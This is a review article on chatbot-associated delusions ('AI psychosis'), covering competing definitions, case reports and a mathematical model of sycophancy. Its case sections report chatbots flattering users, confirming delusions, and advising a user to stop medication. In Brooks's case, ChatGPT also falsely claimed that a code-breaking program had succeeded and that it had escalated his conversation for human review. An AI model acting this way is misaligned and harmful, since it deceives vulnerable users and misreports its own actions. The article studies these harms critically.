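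Critics mostly accept the loop but dislike the name folie à deux. In the classical form of the condition, a person with a psychotic illness passes a delusion on to someone close to them who isn't psychotic. Nielsen and Osler point out that a chatbot isn't ill, so it can't fill the first role, and that both the DSM-5 and the ICD-11 have dropped the condition as a separate diagnosis. Augustin and colleagues add that the user and the chatbot form the delusion together, rather than one passing it to the other, but they would keep the phrase as a metaphor. The preprint *Folie à 1* takes the phrase more literally and treats delusions induced by language models as a variant of folie à deux.

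Augustin and colleagues prefer "amplification spiral", a phrase they take from people who have experienced one. They propose that three traits of chatbots combine to produce it. Suppose the train passenger has been writing for a week about delays and prime numbers, and has started to say that the network is "breathing". The chatbot shows *linguistic alignment*, the copying of a user's words and sentence patterns, if it also begins to write about the network's breathing. It shows *hyperpersonalized generation*, the creation of new material from the user's own ideas and history, if it then connects the delays with the passenger's birthday and their late father's job on the railway. It shows *sycophancy* if it never mentions coincidence.

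The traits can occur separately. For example, a chatbot could copy the passenger's vocabulary while telling them they are wrong. There is separate evidence for each trait, and some of it shows the chatbot and the user influencing each other. Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o in which the chatbot adapted to the user mainly at the first message, while users gradually moved towards its style. Unlike a friend, a chatbot also never changes the subject because it is tired or irritated, so there is time for its replies to become more and more personal.

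Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the traits combine in the way the theory requires. They also suspect that sycophancy may matter most. If sycophancy causes nearly all of the harm, a chatbot that disagreed more readily would remove most of the danger. But if hyperpersonalized generation matters in its own right, a less flattering chatbot could still do harm by finding new connections for the user to think about.

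The framework also doesn't explain why only a minority of users are affected. Augustin and colleagues suggest two routes. In people who already have a psychotic illness, the chatbot's traits act on weaknesses that psychiatrists know well, such as jumping to conclusions. For previously healthy people, Augustin and colleagues think conspiracy belief and cult recruitment are better comparisons, and that schizophrenia is the wrong one. This second route is closest to delusional spiraling as Chandra and colleagues model it, since their simulated user has no illness.

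Nielsen and Osler think all these accounts concentrate too much on belief. Other people help keep a person's sense of reality steady, partly by seeing the same things and disagreeing about them. A chatbot has no view of its own on the world but talks as if it did, and a user who spends most of their time with it can feel that they share a world with someone when they are in effect alone. Nielsen and Osler call the result "existential drift", a gradual shift in a person's whole sense of what is real and ordinary. Some users might feel a growing tension between the chatbot's world and everyone else's, while others might notice nothing because the chatbot's company hides their isolation.

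Existential drift need not involve a delusion or an illness. Nielsen and Osler compare it to what happens in cults and echo chambers, except that those involve other people. They describe the two ways it might unfold as speculative. It would also be hard to measure, because a chat log records what a user wrote but not how ordinary the world felt to them.

Four invented cases show how much the choice of name affects who is included. Each entry is based on the definition's original wording, so some are matters of judgment.

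| Name | Anxiety worsens after weeks of heavy chatbot use; no false belief | Patient with schizophrenia thinks a chatbot is spying on them but hardly uses it | Old delusion returns and grows during long chats | Healthy person becomes sure of a false discovery in long chats, then drops it after an outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis (Au Yeung and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if distressed |
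| AI psychosis (Olisaeloka and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | Probably, since they include Brooks |
| AI-associated delusions; amplification spiral (Augustin and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | Only if the belief was persistent enough |
| AI delusions (Moore and colleagues) | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if the messages show delusional thinking |
| Technological folie à deux (Dohnány and colleagues) | Only if a harmful belief grows too | No | Yes | Yes |
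| Existential drift (Nielsen and Osler) | No | No | Possibly | Only if their wider sense of reality shifted |
| Delusional spiral | No | No | Yes, if confidence rises | Yes |

The spying case falls outside nearly every definition, yet it is just the sort of case that a headline about AI psychosis might include.

### Whether any of this is new

Nielsen and Osler argue against making AI psychosis a new diagnosis, relying on Jaspers's distinction between the content of an experience and its form. If a person sees, remembers or hallucinates a white mouse, the mouse is the content, and seeing, remembering or hallucinating is the form. Content is a poor guide to illness because someone convinced that the neighbours are spying on them may have schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, each of which may need a different treatment. Grouping patients because their delusions all involve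 AI would be a mistake for the same reason.

The forms these delusions take aren't new either. People in the reported cases believe that they have a divine mission, that someone is persecuting them or that a chatbot loves them, and psychiatrists have long recognized delusions of grandeur, persecution and love. Delusions have also long involved machines. James Tilly Matthews, the subject of an 1810 book that is among the oldest records of schizophrenia, thought that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 study of patients who believed in an "influencing machine", with parts such as invisible wires running to the bed. In 2004 psychiatrists reported a patient who felt like a webcam.

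Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, make the same case from the history of media. People with psychosis have long incorporated books, films and music into their delusions, and in different decades patients have reported receiving personal messages from the radio, television and online platforms. Carlbring and Andersson see chatbots as the latest medium to appear in delusions, and AI psychosis as a familiar illness in a contemporary form.

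The usual reply is that chatbots respond to the user. Torous says he can convincingly tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, because television only works one way, but he can't say that about a chatbot. The 1810 patient supplied every detail of the air loom himself, whereas a chatbot can contribute its own details and adjust them to what the user says next. Augustin and colleagues suggest there may be a shift from delusions about technology to delusions that people construct with it. They leave open whether this is a new mechanism or a stronger version of an old one.

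The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Carlbring and Andersson call interactivity a "critical difference" and agree that it makes collusion with a delusion easier. Nielsen and Osler allow that a one-sided relationship that feels like a shared world may be new to psychiatry. They object to the idea of a new illness, while the reply is about a new cause, which can exist without a new illness. For example, doctors would want to know about a new drug that caused heart attacks, even though it would not create a new heart disease.

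It is less clear whether chatbots are a cause in that sense. Nielsen and Osler argue that with so many people using chatbots, there should be far more cases if the technology could produce psychosis by itself. They compare "AI-induced psychosis" to "job loss psychosis", a name that would present one circumstance among many as the whole explanation. People who are already vulnerable may also seek out long conversations. The relatively small number of cases is good evidence against a large effect on the average user, but much weaker evidence against a rare effect. It is also little evidence about spirals that never amount to psychosis, since people who recover from those at home may never see a psychiatrist.

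Nielsen and Osler also worry about the effect of the label on users. Someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot, or picked up a false belief from one, may hide it from family and doctors for fear of being thought psychotic. But they concede that an alarming name can be useful when there is little regulation, because it draws attention to the companies' design choices.

Augustin and colleagues write that no reported case has yet established that a chatbot caused a delusion. They recommend that clinicians ask about chatbot use when a patient has unusual beliefs, and consider the transcripts if that use has been heavy. A chatbot user often has a log of the whole exchange, so a doctor can look up who first suggested what. Patients who heard messages in radio broadcasts left no such record of how the idea grew.

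## Reported cases: journalism, court filings and clinical case reports

Allan Brooks gave the New York Times the full log of his conversations with ChatGPT. In more than 5,000 exchanges, he wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, according to DT Next. The average exchange had roughly 18 words from him and 200 from the chatbot. Most other accounts of spirals rely on less evidence, such as a few published excerpts, a relative's memory or a lawyer's complaint.

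### Allan Brooks

Brooks, who was 47, had used chatbots for a couple of years. He had asked ChatGPT for recipes his sons might like and whether a helping of shepherd's pie would kill his dog, and he came to trust it because the answers seemed right. On 6 May 2025 he watched a video about the digits of pi at his eight-year-old son's request, then asked ChatGPT to explain pi simply.

The conversation moved on to physics. Brooks said that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful." Toner, who reviewed the transcript for the newspaper, considers this exchange the turning point. ChatGPT's answers had been fairly plain and accurate until then, but they became flattering afterwards.

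By midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, ChatGPT had called Brooks's vague idea about "temporal math" revolutionary. Brooks, who hadn't finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy," and listed people without degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. Futurism reports that he and the chatbot settled on the name "chronoarithmics" because "temporal math" was already taken.

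On the fifth day Brooks began to call the chatbot Lawrence, after the butler his friends joked he would have when he got rich. When he wanted proof of the theory, ChatGPT wrote real programs to attack encryption. The programs made little headway, but ChatGPT reported a success that had never happened. The mathematician Terence Tao reviewed the formulas and programs for the newspaper and wasn't persuaded. He said they blurred the technical and looser meanings of terms, which is a warning sign to a mathematician. Brooks couldn't see that, and the long replies with numbered lists looked rigorous to him.

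The supposed success implied that Brooks could break encryption and that the world's payments were unsafe, so ChatGPT urged him to warn people. It drafted messages to security experts and government bodies, including the US National Security Agency, and suggested that he call himself an "independent security researcher" on LinkedIn. Only a mathematician at a US federal agency replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT said the others' silence showed how serious the findings were, and that at least one agency was probably watching him.

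Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. Its claims grew to include a levitation machine and a way to talk to animals. He told NPR (*AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other*, 2026) that he also thought he had uncovered a message from aliens and that the new mathematics had made ChatGPT sentient. He was spending about 14 hours a day on the conversation, skipping meals, sleeping little and smoking more cannabis than usual.

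According to NPR, Brooks began to doubt his theory when none of the authorities responded. He asked ChatGPT once more whether it had all been a hallucination, and it still insisted that the work was sound. He then described the theory to Gemini, which rejected it. ChatGPT acknowledged that the work was not sound only after he confronted it with Gemini's response and argued at length. Brooks had suicidal thoughts afterwards and went into therapy. In November 2025 he sued OpenAI.

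### Adler's analysis of the transcript

With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the whole conversation for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). His most striking finding concerns what happened after Brooks stopped believing.

Brooks wrote that OpenAI needed to know about the conversation immediately. ChatGPT answered that it was escalating it for review. Brooks, by now suspicious, asked whether that was true. ChatGPT said that his distress had automatically set off an internal flag and that it had raised another manually. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it told him the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident."

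ChatGPT could not request a human review or see whether OpenAI's automatic systems had flagged anything. Adler knew this from four years at the company, but he told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the replies were so insistent that he wondered whether OpenAI had added the ability since he left. He asked the company, which confirmed that it hadn't. Brooks now wanted to hear that someone would act, and ChatGPT readily assured him that someone would, just as it had earlier assured him that he had broken encryption.

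OpenAI's actual support channel didn't work well either. Brooks wrote to the support team about the psychological harm and offered full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. When he asked for someone in safety or legal, he got a general message about hallucinations. An agent eventually acknowledged a "critical failure" in OpenAI's safeguards, according to DT Next.

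Adler also ran the transcript through a set of safety classifiers, which are programs that check whether a message has a particular feature. OpenAI developed them in research with MIT and made them public earlier in 2025. The classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique, Futurism reports.

The agreement figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. A chatbot helping someone with a spreadsheet may also agree with nearly everything, and the percentage doesn't show how often ChatGPT agreed with something false. Ordinary use is a less likely explanation for the uniqueness figure, because few ordinary tasks call for telling users how special they are.

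Adler argues that OpenAI had classifiers that could have caught this. He told Nolan that the signal from these classifiers was disconnected from the rest of the company's safety system. It isn't clear whether OpenAI was running them on live conversations, so his result shows what the company could have detected, not what it knew in May. OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

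### Eugene Torres

Torres, the accountant who cut ties with his family, had a shorter and more dangerous episode in the same month. The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025) reports that Torres, 42, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. After a difficult breakup, he asked it about the idea that the world is a simulation. ChatGPT asked whether reality had ever seemed to glitch. He said not really, but that he felt something was wrong with the world. It soon told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake them.

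He spent the next week trying to escape the simulation, chatting with ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day. On its advice, he gave up his sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug, took more ketamine and withdrew from other people. He asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he completely believed he could, and ChatGPT said he wouldn't fall. About five days in, he wrote that a message telling him to get mental help had appeared and then vanished, and ChatGPT attributed it to "the Pattern".

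Torres lost trust when ChatGPT's ideas for raising $20 to renew his subscription failed, and he demanded the truth. ChatGPT responded with a confession that it had manipulated him and 12 other people, and with a new mission for him to expose the deception. He believed this too. When the article appeared, he thought he was in contact with a sentient AI whose morality he had to protect. Jared Moore, who later led the research on chat logs, told the newspaper that the confession was more sycophancy. Unlike Brooks, who already had Gemini's assessment when he received a confession from ChatGPT, Torres had no source other than ChatGPT.

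The article opened with the claim that ChatGPT had distorted Torres's sense of reality. On the blog Daring Fireball, Gruber (2025) objected that plenty of evidence showed the chatbot fed his delusions, but none showed it caused them. Gruber is right that the published evidence doesn't establish what started the episode. Torres and his mother said he had no relevant history of mental illness, but he was taking ketamine and already felt that the world was wrong. But a delusional spiral doesn't require the chatbot to supply the first thought. The transcript is good evidence of who added what, and ChatGPT introduced the Breakers and the 12 other victims.

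### A killing in Connecticut

On 5 August 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found the bodies of Suzanne Adams, 83, and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56. The medical examiner ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide.

Soelberg had posted many of his conversations with ChatGPT online, so some of its replies are public. It told him that the new packaging on a vodka bottle was consistent with a covert attempt to kill him. It also accepted his claim that his mother had tried to drug him through his car's air vents, and rated his risk of delusion as "near zero."

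*KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025) reports that Soelberg already had a history of harmful drinking and a suicide attempt. By that account, his use of ChatGPT was unremarkable at first and became more delusional within a few months.

In December 2025 the executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT accepted all of Soelberg's delusions and built them into a universe in which he was a warrior with a divine purpose. The public chats support the claim that ChatGPT agreed with him, but they can't establish that this led to the killing, because people with persecutory delusions have killed relatives with no chatbot involved.

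In February 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued Google. He alleges that Gemini drew his son into an elaborate delusional world and coached him through suicide, the Pulitzer Center reports. A complaint gives only one side's version, and lawyers quote the messages that help their client. But lawsuits can force companies to hand over full logs and internal records that journalists would not otherwise see.

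### Collections of cases

The Human Line Project, a Canadian support organisation, has the best-known tally of cases. Etienne Brisson, a business coach, began collecting stories after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and was hospitalised involuntarily for three weeks. According to NPR, he wrote to about 25 people on Reddit in the first week and got about 10 replies, six of which described a death or a hospital stay.

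In 2025 The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, put the tally at more than 240 documented cases, and it was close to 300 by the end of that year. In 2026 The Logic reported that the project had helped 357 people since March 2025, which may not be quite the same measure as documented cases. The project's support group has a separate membership that includes relatives and friends. NPR put that membership at around 200, and The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* put it at about 400.

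These numbers can't show how often chatbot users are harmed, because staff and volunteers find cases by searching online forums for stories of harm and sending questionnaires to users or their families. More than 60% of the members reportedly had no history of mental illness. That would be important if it were reliable, but a questionnaire can easily miss undiagnosed illness.

Brisson says the project referred 12 of the 19 people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied, so the logs are only partly an independent check on the stories. Brooks helped found the support group and became the project's first employee in October 2025.

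Morrin and colleagues relied on press reports and examined 17 of them in an early version of their paper. Scientific American lists three recurring themes. Some people, like Torres, believed they had received a revelation about the nature of reality. Others thought the AI was sentient or divine. James, a man in upstate New York, told NPR that he spent $900 on computer equipment to rescue ChatGPT from OpenAI. The third theme was romance or some other attachment. Micky Small, a 54-year-old Los Angeles writer, told CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* that she went to a beach at sunset to meet a fellow writer called Aven, who never came.

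Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, re-sorted the cases in the appendix to Morrin's paper into four themes: grandiose or messianic delusions, AI sentience, romance, and persecution or conspiracy. Brooks's list, drawn from the support group, includes mathematics and logic, spirituality, and persecution. The lists overlap enough to suggest that the content recurs, but the number of themes depends on who sorts the cases.

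The more important disagreement is about symptoms. Morrin saw clear delusions in the press cases but none of the hallucinations or disordered thinking that would suggest schizophrenia. Tong and colleagues think the cases resemble schizophrenia more than delusional disorder, because the beliefs are bizarre and the people withdraw and stop functioning. Both readings depend heavily on journalism, and reporters may never have asked whether people heard voices. Withdrawal is also weak evidence of schizophrenia in someone who spends 14 hours a day with a chatbot, because the chatbot use alone could explain it.

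Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the reports probably mix several conditions. A person might have a psychotic illness or a mood disorder, with delusions that happen to feature AI. AI-related stress might have set off psychosis in someone vulnerable. Someone else might have only an overvalued idea that flattery has strengthened. Telling these apart usually takes a clinical examination.

### Cases that doctors have described

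*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first clinical reports. It describes a 26-year-old medical professional who came to believe that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her dead brother. Some of the replies in her chat log seemed to reinforce these beliefs. She had no previous psychosis, but had depression, anxiety and ADHD, and took an antidepressant and a stimulant. She had two brief episodes, both after losing sleep, and needed hospital care and medication.

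Pierre and colleagues conclude that new psychosis can emerge "in the setting of" immersive chatbot use. This careful wording is appropriate because stimulants and lack of sleep can each contribute to psychosis. Pierre and colleagues suggest watching for users who immerse themselves in a chatbot or treat it as a god.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, whose symptoms had a more obvious alternative cause. At a recreational event he had taken a large amount of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. A week later he came to an emergency department with racing thoughts, having slept about five hours in six nights. He thought his brain had been rewired and perfected and should be studied. He had no hallucinations.

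ChatGPT hadn't agreed with everything, and had advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But when he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care." The reply presented his doubts as a sign of health. Chatbots have similarly told some users who believed they had made a breakthrough that their skepticism showed it was valid.

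He refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and told staff that a chatbot's advice had influenced him. Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded. He was still mildly manic when he entered a private unit, where he recovered over six weeks.

Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative. The timing supports their view, because the transcript starts after the patient took the drugs. The evidence that ChatGPT affected his treatment looks stronger, since he made that connection himself. But he also stopped taking olanzapine at the private unit after agreeing to restrict his chatbot use, so he may have had other reasons for refusing it.

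*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, confusion and no sleep. She had delusions of grandeur, thought that others could hear her thoughts, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. It had told her that a peer she liked returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers.

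Tests showed no physical disease, although she probably had a virus and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. She also had a history of anxiety, depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts, and a family history of mood disorder. Her manic symptoms cleared within three weeks of intensive treatment at home with olanzapine and a short course of sedatives. About two months after the hospital visit she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. Bipolar disorder alone could explain the episode, and it could also explain some of the chatting if early mania made her want to talk all night.

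In August 2026, psychiatrists described a Danish case that is harder to explain without the chatbot. The patient, a man in his twenties, had no personal or family history of mental illness and didn't use drugs. He had friends, a girlfriend and a good relationship with his family. While finishing his master's thesis, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment, and he felt that the chatbot knew him.

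Over the next weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement as old as the universe. He thought he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT encouraged him, linked his ideas to events in the news and urged him to keep them secret from people who didn't understand. He spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament. On the day his family took him to hospital, he had contacted several prominent politicians.

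He left the closed ward on the fifth day. He later said that he had still been psychotic but had known what to say to get out, and that he had never taken the olanzapine his doctors prescribed. Three weeks after he left, the delusions had gone. Seven months after discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

His psychiatrists didn't learn how much ChatGPT had mattered until months afterwards, when they read the log. They diagnosed a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms, and they agree with the patient that it would not have happened without ChatGPT. The timing is consistent with this view, since his family first noticed a change about a month after he uploaded the diary, and he was admitted about three months after the upload.

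Their conclusion still goes further than one case allows. He was under severe strain, with both parents newly ill and another close relative dying. A first manic episode is also not unusual at his age, even in someone who has always been well. He also kept writing to ChatGPT during his hospital stay, so we can't tell from this case what would have happened if he had stopped.

### What a case can and cannot establish

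A dated chat log preserves the chatbot's exact words and shows what came first, but it can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A single case also can't show how common spirals are. That requires counting cases in a group of known size. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, for example, reports 28 cases among 215,712 patients.

In a Wall Street Journal article summarised by the AI Incident Database, Joe Pierre, the psychiatrist who reported the 26-year-old's case, asked why someone would "just happen" to become psychotic while using a chatbot. But ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some people who were going to become psychotic anyway are certain to be using it at the time and to tell it what they are thinking. Their logs would contain delusions and agreeable replies even if the replies made no difference.

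Sleep loss appears in most of these cases and is difficult to interpret. Too little sleep can trigger mania, mania makes people sleep less, and a chatbot that always answers can keep someone awake. The 13-year-old told her doctors that she stayed up for five hours at night talking to it. If the chatbot harmed her by keeping her awake, sleep loss is part of that explanation rather than a rival to it. The Danish man is a partial exception. His smartwatch generally recorded about eight hours of sleep a night, although his family thought he was sleeping less when his behaviour first changed.

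Drug use raises a similar problem. Shah and Morrin's patient took drugs before the recorded conversation began. Torres was already using ketamine and took more on ChatGPT's advice. Brooks used more cannabis as the conversation became more stressful. He disputes that cannabis played any part, because he had smoked it for decades without trouble.

An earlier illness doesn't settle what caused a delusion either. The New York Times reported that Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old Florida man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, had used ChatGPT for years without problems before he began writing a novel with it in March 2025. He fell in love with an AI entity called Juliet, and in April he came to believe that OpenAI had killed her. He charged at police with a knife, and they shot him dead. His illness made another episode likely at some point. The years of harmless use suggest that something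 changed that spring, but the change could have been in the chatbot, the illness, or his use of ChatGPT to write a novel.

Press coverage is also biased towards certain cases. ChatGPT told Torres to alert the media, and technology reporters at the New York Times had received quite a few messages from users whose chatbots had told them to do something similar. People who think they have a secret to expose are therefore more likely to end up in a newspaper than people who are privately in love with a chatbot. Publicity then brings in more cases. James realised what had happened to him while reading about Brooks, and the Danish man contacted a journalist after reading about American cases. Both may have been right to see their own experience in those reports, but people can also use such a report to explain an episode that had several causes.

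### Overconfidence, spiral or delusion

The table sorts the cases by the distinctions drawn earlier. Its entries are judgments based on published accounts, except for the diagnoses that doctors made in person.

| Case | Did the chats increase confidence in a false belief? | Was there a clinical delusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Louis, a friend of Brooks | Only at second hand | No sign of one |
| Brooks | Yes | Disputed |
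| James | Yes | Probably not |
| Torres | Yes | Possibly |
| Soelberg | Probably | Very likely |
| Patient of Pierre and colleagues | Probably | Yes |
| Patient of Shah and Morrin | Possibly, but after heavy drug use | Yes |
| Aquilina's patient | Probably | Yes |
| Danish man | Yes | Yes |

Louis comes closest to ordinary overconfidence. He saw screenshots of Brooks's conversation, told Brooks he might be onto something and felt a little jealous. He was too sure of a bad idea, but no chatbot was adjusting its answers to him. People like Louis seldom appear in collections of cases because their overconfidence has few consequences.

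James believed that he was rescuing a conscious being, which sounds more like a delusion than anything Louis thought. But a newspaper article about somebody else was enough to make him reconsider. Torres realized that one of ChatGPT's stories was false, but immediately accepted another. He kept believing that ChatGPT had a special purpose for him, so a clinical delusion is more plausible in his case, though a psychiatrist would need to examine him to determine that.

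A chatbot can also contribute to psychosis without a spiral. Shah and Morrin cite the case of a man who became psychotic after taking bromide, reportedly at a chatbot's suggestion. He had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months, and the resulting poisoning, rather than a chatbot agreeing with him, caused his paranoia and hallucinations.

Two clinicians assessed Brooks's case differently. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, read hundreds of pages of the chats and saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features," DT Next reports. She pointed to the long hours, the missed meals and sleep, and the grandiose plans. The therapist who began seeing Brooks that July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan worked from a transcript of the episode, and the therapist met him only after it had ended. Brooks could have been manic without ever having a fixed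 delusion.

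## Mathematical models of how a chatbot can drive a false belief

Chandra and colleagues built a model that can simulate a conversation thousands of times with more, less or no flattery from the chatbot, to compare the results. Nobody can do this with a real case, such as Allan Brooks's three weeks with a chatbot that flattered him. The simulated user is only a few lines of probability theory, so the results apply to real people only as far as they resemble that user.

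### One round of the conversation

The train passenger who wonders whether delays follow the prime numbers fits the model well. Suppose the delays are in fact random. "The pattern is real" is then the false hypothesis, and "it's a coincidence" is the true one. Each round has four steps:

1. The passenger voices an opinion drawn at random from their current belief. A passenger who is 70% sure of the pattern speaks up for it in about 70% of rounds and for coincidence in the rest.
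2. The chatbot privately looks at two data points, such as the morning's delays and the evening's. Each has a 3/5 chance of fitting the primes if the pattern is real and a 2/5 chance if it isn't.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. An impartial reply gives one of the two data points, picked at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever would most raise the passenger's belief in the opinion they just voiced.
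4. The passenger updates their belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The simulated chatbot has no information about whether the pattern is real and isn't programmed to convince anyone that it is. If the passenger expresses doubt, a sycophantic reply supports the doubt. Any lasting false belief develops through the exchange between them.

Chandra and colleagues write π (pi) for the chance that any given reply is sycophantic, so a chatbot is always impartial at π = 0 and always sycophantic at π = 1. As a rough guide to real chatbots, they cite Fanous and colleagues, who measured sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% across several leading models. These rates correspond only loosely to π. Batista and Griffiths (2026) report in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that the same research found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but that models gave up a correct answer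 for an incorrect one in only 14.7%.

In the main simulations, the user starts undecided, giving the false hypothesis a 50% chance of being true. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They then counted the catastrophic spirals, conversations in which the user at some point became 99% sure of the false hypothesis.

### Users who trust the chatbot

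The simulations involve two kinds of user and two kinds of sycophantic chatbot. A naive user takes every reply to be impartial. An informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, starts with no idea how often, and estimates that frequency, π, while also judging whether the hypothesis is true. One kind of chatbot fabricates a data point when neither of the real ones suits the user. The other, the factual sycophant, can only choose between the real ones.

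| | Chatbot that can fabricate | Factual sycophant |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Spirals become more common as π rises, reaching 50% of conversations at π = 1 | Fewer spirals, but still more as π rises |
| Informed user | Far fewer spirals; significantly above the impartial baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5, then declining | Far fewer than for naive users, but significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 |

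For naive users, both chatbots produce significantly more spirals than an impartial one, even at π = 0.1. But the two rows of the table are on very different scales. According to the trade site PPC Land, the charts' vertical axis runs to 60% for naive users and only 1.5% for informed users.

Most of the naive user's results can be worked out from the settings with simple arithmetic. The percentages in the rest of this discussion of naive users are calculations, apart from the 50% rate. As in the earlier example, a report that fits the primes multiplies the passenger's odds on the pattern by 1.5, and a report that doesn't fit divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the number of each kind matters. The passenger needs 12 more reports that fit than reports that don't to go from 50% to above 99%.

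An impartial chatbot reports a fitting day 40% of the time, because that is how often the random delays fit. The chance that fitting days ever outnumber the other days by 12 is (2/3)^12, or about 0.77%. The chance that this happens within 100 rounds is about 0.7%.

At π = 1, the fabricating chatbot's reports always match the opinion the passenger has just voiced, so they carry no information about trains. The first reply moves the passenger's belief in the pattern from 50% to either 60% or 40%. At 60%, the passenger is more likely to voice belief in the pattern in the next round, and the chatbot then gives another report that supports it. This process soon becomes self-sustaining. The same happens in the other direction from 40%, so half of the passengers end up sure of the pattern and half sure of coincidence.

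To separate the effect of sycophancy from that of false reports alone, the researchers simulated a control chatbot that fabricates just as often but at random, regardless of what the user thinks. Random fabrication also caused spirals, but significantly fewer than flattery did at every value of π above zero. At π = 1, the random chatbot's reports amount to coin tosses, which get 12 ahead in the false direction within 100 rounds about 23% of the time. The difference between 23% and 50% is the effect of the feedback loop.

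The factual sycophant is more constrained because it can report only true facts. When the passenger speaks in favour of the pattern, the chatbot can support it if at least one of its two data points fits. Both fail to fit 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so the chatbot can report a true fact that supports the false pattern in the other 64% of rounds. An impartial chatbot would report such a fact 40% of the time. When the passenger voices doubt, the factual sycophant reports a fitting data point only if both fit, which happens 16% of the time.

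If p is the passenger's belief in the pattern, the overall chance of a report that supports it is therefore

0.64 × p + 0.16 × (1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.48 × p

For an undecided passenger, the chance of a fitting report is 40%, the same as the impartial rate, so on average the flattery makes no difference at the start. Once p passes about 71%, the chance exceeds 50% and the reports tend to carry the passenger further from the truth. Below that level, they tend to bring the passenger back towards it. A passenger who starts at 50% passes 71% after hearing three more fitting reports than non-fitting ones. Although every statement they hear is true, about 15% of passengers would eventually become 99% sure of the pattern in a conversation with no time limit, and somewhat fewer would do so within 100 rounds.

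A similar calculation gives the amount of sycophancy at which a false certainty starts to sustain itself. A passenger who is almost sure of the pattern nearly always speaks up for it. If the chatbot can fabricate, more than half of its reports will then support the pattern once π exceeds 1/6, or about 17%. For the factual sycophant, the threshold is 5/12, or about 42%. Below these levels, passengers still reach 99% confidence more often than they would with an impartial chatbot, but only by bad luck, and the rest of the conversation tends to correct them. Preventing fabrication therefore reduces the number of spirals and, if π is below 5/12, also makes many of them temporary.

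### Users who suspect flattery

The informed user can learn that the chatbot is sycophantic by noticing that its reports agree with whatever the user says. In the simulations, informed users' estimates of π ended up higher on average when the chatbot was more sycophantic. Users with a highly sycophantic chatbot came to discount its reports and stayed near 50%, so they avoided the false belief but also failed to learn the truth. When the chatbot was less sycophantic, users gave its reports more weight and moved towards the truth.

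This explains why spirals become less common for informed users once a fabricating chatbot flatters more than about half the time. Its constant agreement lets them recognize the flattery, so a chatbot is more dangerous when it is honest often enough to earn some trust. Flattery usually caused more spirals than random fabrication, but at π = 0.8 or more, random fabrication caused more. Random falsehoods don't track the user's opinions, so an informed user has less chance of noticing them.

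Informed users spiral more often with a sycophantic chatbot restricted to true facts than with one that fabricates. Chandra and colleagues suspect that flattery is harder to detect in selected facts than in inventions. This is plausible because, at π = 1, a fabricating chatbot always agrees with the passenger, while a factual one contradicts them in 36% of the rounds in which they speak up for the pattern, which can make it look like an independent source.

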